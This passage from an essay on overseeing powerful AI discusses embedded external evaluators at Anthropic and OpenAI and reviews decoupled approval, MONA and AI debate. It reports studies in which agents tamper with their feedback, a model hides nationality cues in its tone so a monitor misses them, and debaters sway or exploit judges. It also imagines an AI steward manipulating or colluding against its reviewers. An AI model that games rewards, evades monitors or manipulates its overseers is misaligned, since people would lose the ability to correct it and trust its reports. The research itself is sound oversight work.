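Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed on 12 September 2026 that companies building the most advanced AI give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", according to Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Later that month, executives of six large technology companies signed a White House document that included a voluntary pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

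Until then, outsiders had mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do serious harm while a company is still using it internally. The danger a model poses also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a test of the model doesn't reveal. Evaluation awareness is another reason to look beyond test results.

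Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was Accenture, a large consulting firm. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes testing models and their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

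Anthropic currently pays Accenture directly for its work, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*. It eventually wants governments or pooled funds to pay, which would be closer to the Gujarat experiment. It was also discussing trial evaluations with non-profit groups, including METR, in which the groups would use their own resources. The present arrangement resembles the old Gujarat system because the company under review chooses and pays the reviewer. Accenture's reports may be better than the old audits, but readers will find it harder to know how much weight to give favourable ones.

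On the day Anthropic announced the partnership, the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation groups, published an open letter titled *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 100 people signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The signatories ask that evaluators keep control of what they write, have no other significant business with AI companies, and get access similar to that of the most senior employees doing comparable work. They also say that companies should embed several organisations and let them say publicly where they disagree, that evaluators should be able to speak directly to a company's board, and that evaluators' funding should be safe even if their findings are unwelcome.

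Some of the signatories lead organisations that want to do this work, so they have an interest in generous terms. The demands are still reasonable, because each one addresses a way a host could influence the review. However, none covers who supplies the AI tools that evaluators use to analyse evidence.

The letter points to AEF-1, the Forum's standard for independent evaluation, as an example of how to put such conditions into practice. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to confirm or refute a developer's specific safety claims. This makes it harder for either side to be vague, and a refuted claim is a clear result. But the design is incomplete as a backstop, because nobody may have made a claim about a value that the metrics miss. A steward could defend 20 claims about health and safety without saying whether people still run their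 own lives. Reviewers would therefore need the right to add their own claims.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study the safety or inner workings of AI systems. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes Apollo's arrangement. Six people will spend four months inside OpenAI examining whether models try to undermine human control of those models or their successors. They will study whether training encourages this behavior, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens during internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

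OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly describe the limits of its access. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that the access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information for security, technical or intellectual-property reasons, but not merely because it is unfavourable.

OpenAI also selects the employees to whom Apollo may speak, though Apollo can suggest others. The evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report republished by Boise State Public Radio. No evaluator can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help outsiders find their blind spots.

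Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. Apollo may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something and how that limits its conclusions, according to an explanation quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The confirmation requirement protects OpenAI from rumours and careless remarks. But a worried employee would have to let the company know she was talking to the evaluators, and after the October dismissals she might well decide not to. At Phoenix, these rules would have required the schedulers to go through the hospital before telling an inspector about the false dates.

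Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed, called Altman's promise of employee-like access an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators, and that they can ask to speak to more people. Mowshowitz thinks the programme is worth having, particularly since OpenAI started it voluntarily, but he doesn't think it fulfils Altman's pledge.

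EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo considers the access OpenAI gave it too narrow for a credible embedded assessment, and that Transluce said its access was not comparable to an employee's. The evaluators' freedom to describe these limits is one point in the arrangement's favour, because the public would otherwise have been left to assume they had seen everything.

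### The first findings from inside a company

As of early December 2026, no evaluator appointed under the September pledges seems to have published its full findings. The closest equivalent is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Anthropic and METR had arranged this work before Amodei's proposal. In a post printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish described it as separate from the embedded-evaluator programme. In practice it was very similar. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for over 11 weeks, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data.

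METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's index of test scores, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with an uncertainty range of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio was 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to such tests. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

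Access changed METR's estimate. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR's figure was higher than the 1.7 times Anthropic had published earlier because it included models the company had not released. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort and because individual speed differs from the speed of a whole company.

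In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models had been low. But it thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, which an evaluator eager to please would probably have left out.

Outsiders have trouble checking any of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions and describe in general terms what was missing. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the evidence was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

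That may be true, but the public can't test it without seeing the evidence. A steward could make the same argument, sometimes honestly, by saying that a full account of how it prevents epidemics would help someone start one. Using several evaluators, as the letter requests, would partly address this. A second group that saw the same evidence and reached its own conclusion could act as a back-check without anything becoming public. The check would be less useful if both groups hoped to be invited back by the same company.

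METR took no payment from Anthropic, but Anthropic gave it free use of AI models, which METR used mostly for data analysis. The company under review therefore supplied some of the tools used to review it. Nothing suggests that this distorted the results, and the report might have been worse with a weaker model. The table compares METR's arrangement with Apollo's.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
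|---|---|---|
| Who chose the reviewer | Anthropic invited METR | OpenAI chose Apollo |
| Access | Internal data, unreleased models' results, interviews | Agreed claims, models and periods, approved staff |
| Time inside | Just over 11 weeks | Four months |
| Publication | METR's own conclusions, with redactions by Anthropic | Apollo's own conclusions, with redactions by OpenAI |
| Tools | Free use of Anthropic's AI models | Tools and computing power from OpenAI |

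### Who funds the evaluators

Bak-Coleman doubts that such groups should be called independent even when companies don't pay them. He argues that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities, which in turn fund evaluation groups, many of them connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good as effectively as possible. He adds that people move between the companies, the charities and the evaluation groups. He asks how the public would react if a charity funded by oil investors paid for the inspection of BP and Shell. He also uses METR's own test against it, asking whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would trust the assessment materially less.

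People involved in the AI Evaluator Forum responded to Bak-Coleman by pointing him to AEF-1, a standard he then criticised at length in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026). The standard includes a question about whether any evaluator works for the company under review, or for a direct competitor, at the same time. The question doesn't cover someone who left last month, recently finished consulting there or has a job offer. One of METR's evaluators at Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job, yet METR could correctly answer "No". By contrast, the journal *PNAS* asks authors about the previous 48 months.

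Bak-Coleman also notes that AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose a competitor's ownership stake but doesn't clearly forbid a competitor from controlling them. For example, Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI, though he doesn't claim that Anthropic controls Goodfire. He also argues that the standard can't address an evaluator's hope of future access, and that it lets donors keep undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

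A few more lines on a form, covering the last four years and current job talks, would close some of these gaps. The METR example is also less damning than it sounds, since Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is METR's own list of disclosures. Readers could learn about the conflict there even though the checklist did not cover it.

Funding ties are harder to judge, because they give evaluators reasons to be biased but don't show whether their findings are biased, or in which direction. A donor with shares in an AI company might prefer reassuring reports, while a charity founded out of fear of AI might prefer alarming ones. Almost everyone who can evaluate an advanced model learned how at an AI company or in the small research community around it, so a strict rule against such ties would leave very few evaluators. Nuclear regulators have a similar problem finding independent engineers. In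 the Gujarat experiment, auditors reported more truthfully after changes to how they were chosen, paid and checked, which suggests focusing more on evaluators' incentives than on their backgrounds.

A government or an industry-wide levy could fund a pool that pays for AI evaluations. A public body would assign evaluators at random from a qualified list and send a second team to repeat some of the work. The list would be short at first, and choosing at random among four groups with the same donors would remove less pressure than choosing among hundreds of auditors. Even so, a company could not reward a favorable report with another contract.

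### When the evaluators need the steward

In Gujarat, the researchers, the central pool and the back-checking agency were all outside the factories' control. An AI company also operates in a country with courts, banks, newspapers and other employers that it doesn't run. A society with a steward might have trouble finding anything outside the steward's control. The steward could manage the budget that pays the evaluators, the register their names are drawn from, and the hospital that treats their children. The evaluators could have this in mind even if nobody threatened them.

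People could set up some protection before the handover, such as an endowment with its own trustees, lots drawn in public with physical dice, and computers and AI assistants that the steward didn't build and can't update. Each would need maintenance, and in an economy run by the steward, the spare parts and engineers might eventually come from the steward too. Evaluators from another country could help, unless that country relied on the same steward or had its own reasons for wanting a bad verdict.

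Back-checks could also be harder, because a steward may control the records of what it did, whereas a second team can measure the smoke from a chimney directly. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) uses an economic model to show that random audits reliably deter misconduct only where the evidence survives attempts to hide it.

Evaluators would also be affected by their own verdict. When the nuclear commission closes a plant, its inspectors still get electricity from other plants. If evaluators recommended switching off a steward that ran the food supply, transport and hospitals, they and everyone they knew might suffer at once, while the harm they had found might be slow and uncertain. At Davis-Besse, concern about a single company's finances was enough to delay an inspection. Evaluators of a steward would have far stronger reasons to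 let it run for another year, even if they controlled their own budget, access, timetable, publications and tools.

An honest verdict would be less frightening if the steward could be replaced in one region or one service at a time. This would require keeping people or other systems ready to take over the work, which would take resources that the steward could always show a better use for.

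## Training methods and opposing AI advisers

Reviewers' dependence on a steward for food and electricity would matter less if the steward gained nothing by influencing them. Two training methods are meant to remove that gain. Another proposal lets an AI system argue for its own goals but gives reviewers a second AI to argue against it.

### Asking about actions the system did not take

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes an automated assistant that regularly asks its user how satisfied they are. If developers trained it on the answers, it might learn to make the user easier to satisfy, because people rate an action after it has had a chance to affect them.

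With decoupled approval, the system picks two actions independently, using the same probabilities for both. It carries out one, asks people about the other, and learns only from their answer.

Suppose a steward can either improve a town's clinics or run a publicity campaign. People in their usual mood would give the clinics 6 points and the campaign 2, but a campaign puts them in such a good mood that they add 10 points to whatever they rate next. In ordinary approval training, the clinics get 6 and the campaign gets 12, so the steward learns to run campaigns. With decoupled approval, if the steward carries out each action half the time, the good mood affects half the questions about clinics and half the questions about campaigns. This raises both average ratings by 5 points, to 11 for clinics and 7 for campaigns, so the steward learns to prefer clinics.

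Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated world where an agent collected apples. The agent's feedback passed through pairs of blocks. The distance between the two blocks in a pair represented a number, so the agent could tamper with its feedback by moving a block.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trial and error for reward | 78% | 1.0 |
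| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards the agent could not tamper with | 6% | 14.8 |

The 6% in the last row probably reflects accidental knocks, since that agent gained nothing by moving blocks. Decoupled approval did equally well on tampering and lost about 7% of the score. Most of the improvement came from having the agent seek approval for each action separately, which gave it no reason to look for blocks to move. Decoupling then reduced tampering with blocks it came across by chance. The penalty failed because the agent learned to move two blocks alternately, a little at a time, which evaded the detector in 46% of episodes.

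The mathematical guarantee holds only if tampering raises every rating equally, and Uesato and colleagues think that assumption is too strong for many real situations. A steward that persuaded residents they had never gained much from having a say would raise their approval of closing the town council, but not of better clinics. Decoupling doesn't cancel that kind of influence, because residents would rate the closure more highly whenever the steward asked about it.

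The method also assumes that people can accurately judge actions they haven't seen. In the experiment, a program that had already learned the game from its true scores supplied the approval, but no such program exists for governing a town.

### Rewarding a plan before its results

Some tampering takes several steps. For example, a steward might design an easy survey this year so that it scores well on it next year. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training method for such cases, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. The optimisation is myopic because training for each step ignores any reward that comes later. The approval is non-myopic because people predict how useful the step will be, and the system is rewarded for their prediction. The steward would therefore earn approval for the survey only if it seemed like a good survey.

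In one experiment, a language model processed invented loan applications. It first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewrite. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, but whether income exceeded expenses predicted it only 70% of the time.

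With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through its tone. It treated a Welsh applicant's finances as a good sign, but warned that an otherwise identical English applicant had very little money left over. The monitor did not flag this. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the model's performance fell sharply, which shows that its decisions depended on nationality.

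With MONA, the model's only reward for the rewrite came from satisfying the monitor, so it gained nothing by using the rewrite to help its later decision. Its decisions were about as good as possible without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality made little difference to them.

The experiment doesn't show that the penalty taught the model to hide its signals. The researchers once rewarded mentions of nationality by mistake, and the ordinary model still kept them out of the text. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training.

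The hidden signals came back when approval depended on results. In one variation, the researchers approved a rewrite according to how well a fixed copy of the model made decisions using it, and the system learned to influence that copy through its tone. Asking people again a year later is a good way to discover harm, but if developers trained the steward on those later answers, the steward would likewise have a reason to manipulate them. A society could instead use the answers only to decide whether to keep the steward, though even that would put some pressure on developers to build stewards that score well.

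MONA can improve real performance while lowering the measured score. In another experiment, a model wrote tests for a computer program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, the model wrote simple tests that were easy to pass. The MONA model scored lower on its own tests but wrote better programs, as measured by tests it hadn't written.

But MONA would miss some good plans. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would find it difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce such a move, because people reward only steps whose point they can see. They don't recommend the method for current systems, where they think better monitoring is enough. Missing such plans could be a serious loss for a steward, since one reason to hand over decisions is that AIs may solve problems people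 can't. Letting a system plan a few steps ahead would recover some of these plans, but it would also make tampering more likely.

Under MONA, a plan that merely sounds good can still win approval. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA system has no incentive to influence later rewards, but it still has an incentive to influence the approval it is about to receive, for instance by convincing a rater that its plan will turn out well. Letting the system explain its plan can make this worse. An AI steward that wanted to close a town council would gain nothing by rigging next year's survey, but it would still gain by carefully choosing the 37 reasons it gives for the closure.

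The researchers advise making each step small enough for people to evaluate. That is easier with a paragraph of text than with a housing policy, whose effects may take decades to appear. MONA also removes only the incentive that training creates, so if a system had acquired aims of its own, it might still plan many steps ahead to achieve them.

### Two AIs in front of a judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed having two AIs argue for different answers to a question while a person decides who is right. Each AI is rewarded for winning. The researchers hoped that telling a convincing lie would be harder than refuting one, so that the best way to win would be to tell the truth.

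The judge doesn't have to understand the whole question. For example, a steward's adviser might cite a survey to argue that a rehousing programme made residents happier. An opposing adviser replies that the survey left out 400 people who had moved away. The first adviser says the survey did include them. The judge can then compare the survey with a list of former residents, which is much easier than evaluating the programme from scratch.

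In theory, if both debaters argue perfectly, a judge who can check only fairly simple steps could settle much harder questions. But by 2018 the researchers had tried only a basic version with images of handwritten digits, and they said debates in ordinary language still needed testing with human judges.

### When rivals reveal more

*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) shows that competition between persuaders doesn't always bring out more information. Courts, rules on media ownership and American free-speech law all draw on the idea that it does.

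This holds in the earlier example of Bayesian persuasion, where a steward's slanted inquiry won approval for 30 good policies and 30 bad ones. Suppose a rival wants reviewers to reject every policy and can investigate whatever it likes. It would investigate the 60 approved policies and expose the 30 bad ones, and reviewers would then be right about all 100. Redesigning the inquiry wouldn't help the steward, because the rival would gain by exposing any bad policies that reviewers were about to approve. But if the rival could expose only 40% of bad policies, it would be no better than the weak independent check described earlier, and the steward could cancel out its benefit.

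Under Gentzkow and Kamenica's condition, each persuader can add to what the others have disclosed and, acting alone, bring about any more informative result that the group could produce together. Rivals then never reveal less than they would if they colluded, whatever their goals. A companion paper, *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016), finds that greater competition tends to increase disclosure when each persuader can choose any inquiry, including one that builds on a rival's.

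The condition can fail if each adviser has only part of the evidence. Suppose one adviser has complaints filed by number, without place names, and another has the list that matches numbers to towns. Neither can expose a badly run town alone. Reviewers who split the records among advisers, perhaps for security, could therefore lose the benefit of having rivals. Each adviser would need access to all the records and some way to check that they were complete.

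The basic idea has some experimental support. In a laboratory test reported in *Competition in Persuasion* (Wu and Ye, 2021), two competing senders revealed more information in total than one sender did.

Reviewers could also have several AIs compete for the right to run a service. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) models similar rivals, who reveal more about their own proposals as their number grows but reveal everything only in the limit of infinitely many rivals. *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (2020) finds that the judge gets the full benefit of the information if rivals are even slightly unsure what the others want. Copies of one AI might know each other's aims too well for this to help.

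### Debates with human judges

Two recent experiments measured how often people answered correctly before and after hearing AI advisers. Both compared debates with sessions where a single adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had 68 people judge whether claims about COVID-19 were true. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested unfamiliar scientific and technological topics and arranged for about half their judges to start with a false general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

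| Experiment | Advisers | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims | Two, in debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| COVID-19 claims | One | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Science and technology | Two, in debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Science and technology | One | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The large rise in the second experiment is partly misleading, because that group started below the 50% expected from guessing. Final accuracy is more informative, and in both experiments it was about nine or ten percentage points higher after a debate than after hearing one adviser.

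The single adviser is an easy benchmark to beat, though, and Recchia and colleagues note that other researchers have criticised its use. If an adviser were right 75% of the time, people who always believed it would do better than the judges in either debate.

For human review to work as a safeguard, it matters more whether people keep a correct objection when an AI argues against it. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, people who were right kept their answer only 49% of the time when a single adviser contradicted them. In the debates, people who started out right changed to a wrong answer in about 12% to 20% of cases, depending on their initial confidence. Those judges always heard one AI argue for their original answer, which may have made it easier to keep.

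Carro and colleagues also combined judgements into group votes. When they gave more weight to confident judges, groups were right 46% of the time before a debate and 65% after it. In a separate test, letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63% before the discussion and 62% after. Review panels might therefore benefit from voting privately first.

Debate doesn't stop people from being swayed by style. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, showed 369 people AI debates about detective stories in which one suspect was known to be guilty. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to add jargon, length, logical fallacies, or an early claim that judges might fix on. The rewritten side sometimes accused the guilty suspect and sometimes an innocent one. The rewriting moved verdicts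 about 9 percentage points towards the rewritten side (uncertainty range 3 to 14 points).

The researchers kept only rewritten debates that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary debates might show a smaller effect. But rewarding an AI for winning would also select for whatever sways judges.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the guilty suspect spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. This suggests that order matters, but there were only four stories, and the order never changed within a story. The guilty suspect may have been easier to identify in the two stories where that side went first.

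People who mentioned physical evidence when explaining their verdicts were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Asking judges to check the evidence for each argument before they decide might help, though the study didn't test this.

### Shared blind spots and arguments that take too long

Opposing advisers are less useful if they have the same faults. Like AI whistleblowers with similar training, both might fail to notice that people have lost control of their lives. Reviewers could order one adviser to argue that this has happened, but they would first have to think of the possibility. If an adviser always objects, reviewers learn little from the fact that it objected, so they would have to judge each objection on its evidence.

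Advisers might also collude. If the steward chose both of them, or could reward them later, the supposed opponent might attack minor mistakes and leave serious ones alone. A lively debate could then make the steward look more trustworthy than if there had been no debate.

Using several AI judges wouldn't necessarily help. Carro and colleagues instructed AI judges to start with true or false beliefs and had them discuss debates in panels of seven. When all seven were copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, they gave up a right answer 11% of the time and a wrong one 28% of the time. The researchers also gave judges in the mixed panels invented demographic profiles, so the variety of models may not explain the whole improvement.

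Some true claims are hard to defend briefly. Suppose a steward has refused 3,000 small requests from residents, each for a plausible reason. Anyone arguing that the residents no longer run their own lives has to describe the overall pattern, but the steward's adviser can defend any single refusal in two sentences. Carro and colleagues limited each debater to three turns of 100 words, which would leave little room to describe the pattern.

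Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) address a mathematical version of this problem in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. They point out that the original theory let the honest debater take an exponential number of steps. For an argument with 50 two-way choices, that could mean exploring about a quadrillion paths. They designed debates that an honest debater can win with far less work, even against a dishonest one that does an exponential amount. However, their proofs concern precisely defined computations, and nobody has shown how to put a question about self-direction in that form.

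*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes a 2025 study of four games that tested how well weaker AI overseers could supervise stronger systems. Debate did best for a given gap in strength between overseer and system, but success in all four games fell as the supervised system became stronger.

The evidence is also mixed on what AIs learn when developers train them through debate. Carro and colleagues cite one study in which this training reduced reward gaming and another in which debaters learned to exploit the judge.

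### Judging a society without an answer key

Researchers could score these debates because they knew which claims were true and which suspect was guilty. Nobody has such an answer key for a society, but the thorough investigations suggested earlier, of a few randomly chosen decisions, could provide a small one if reviewers kept the findings secret. Other reviewers would then hear AI debates about the same decisions, and comparing their conclusions with the secret findings would show whether the debates had helped.

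Having AI advisers argue opposing sides would work for questions such as whether a housing office discouraged people from applying. It couldn't settle whether two more years of life are worth having less say over where one lives. Both advisers could argue their side of that question without saying anything false, so the difficulty of defending lies wouldn't help reviewers decide. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) used subjective questions and found the effect its title describes. If both advisers favoured longer life, the one assigned to defend self-direction might argue less well, and reviewers could mistake a weak performance for a weak position. People who hold that view would be better placed to defend it.

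Approval in advance has a different advantage for questions of value. People judge a change by the standards they hold before it happens, so the steward can't win their approval by letting them get used to it first. But they might reject changes they would later be glad of, such as literacy lessons they resent at first.

This protection also weakens over a series of changes. Residents might let the steward decide planning appeals, get used to that, and a few years later let it decide what to build. After a few more years they might agree to close the council, which they would have refused at the start. Training with MONA would give the steward no incentive to plan this series, but people whose standards had been altered by earlier changes could still approve each new one in advance.
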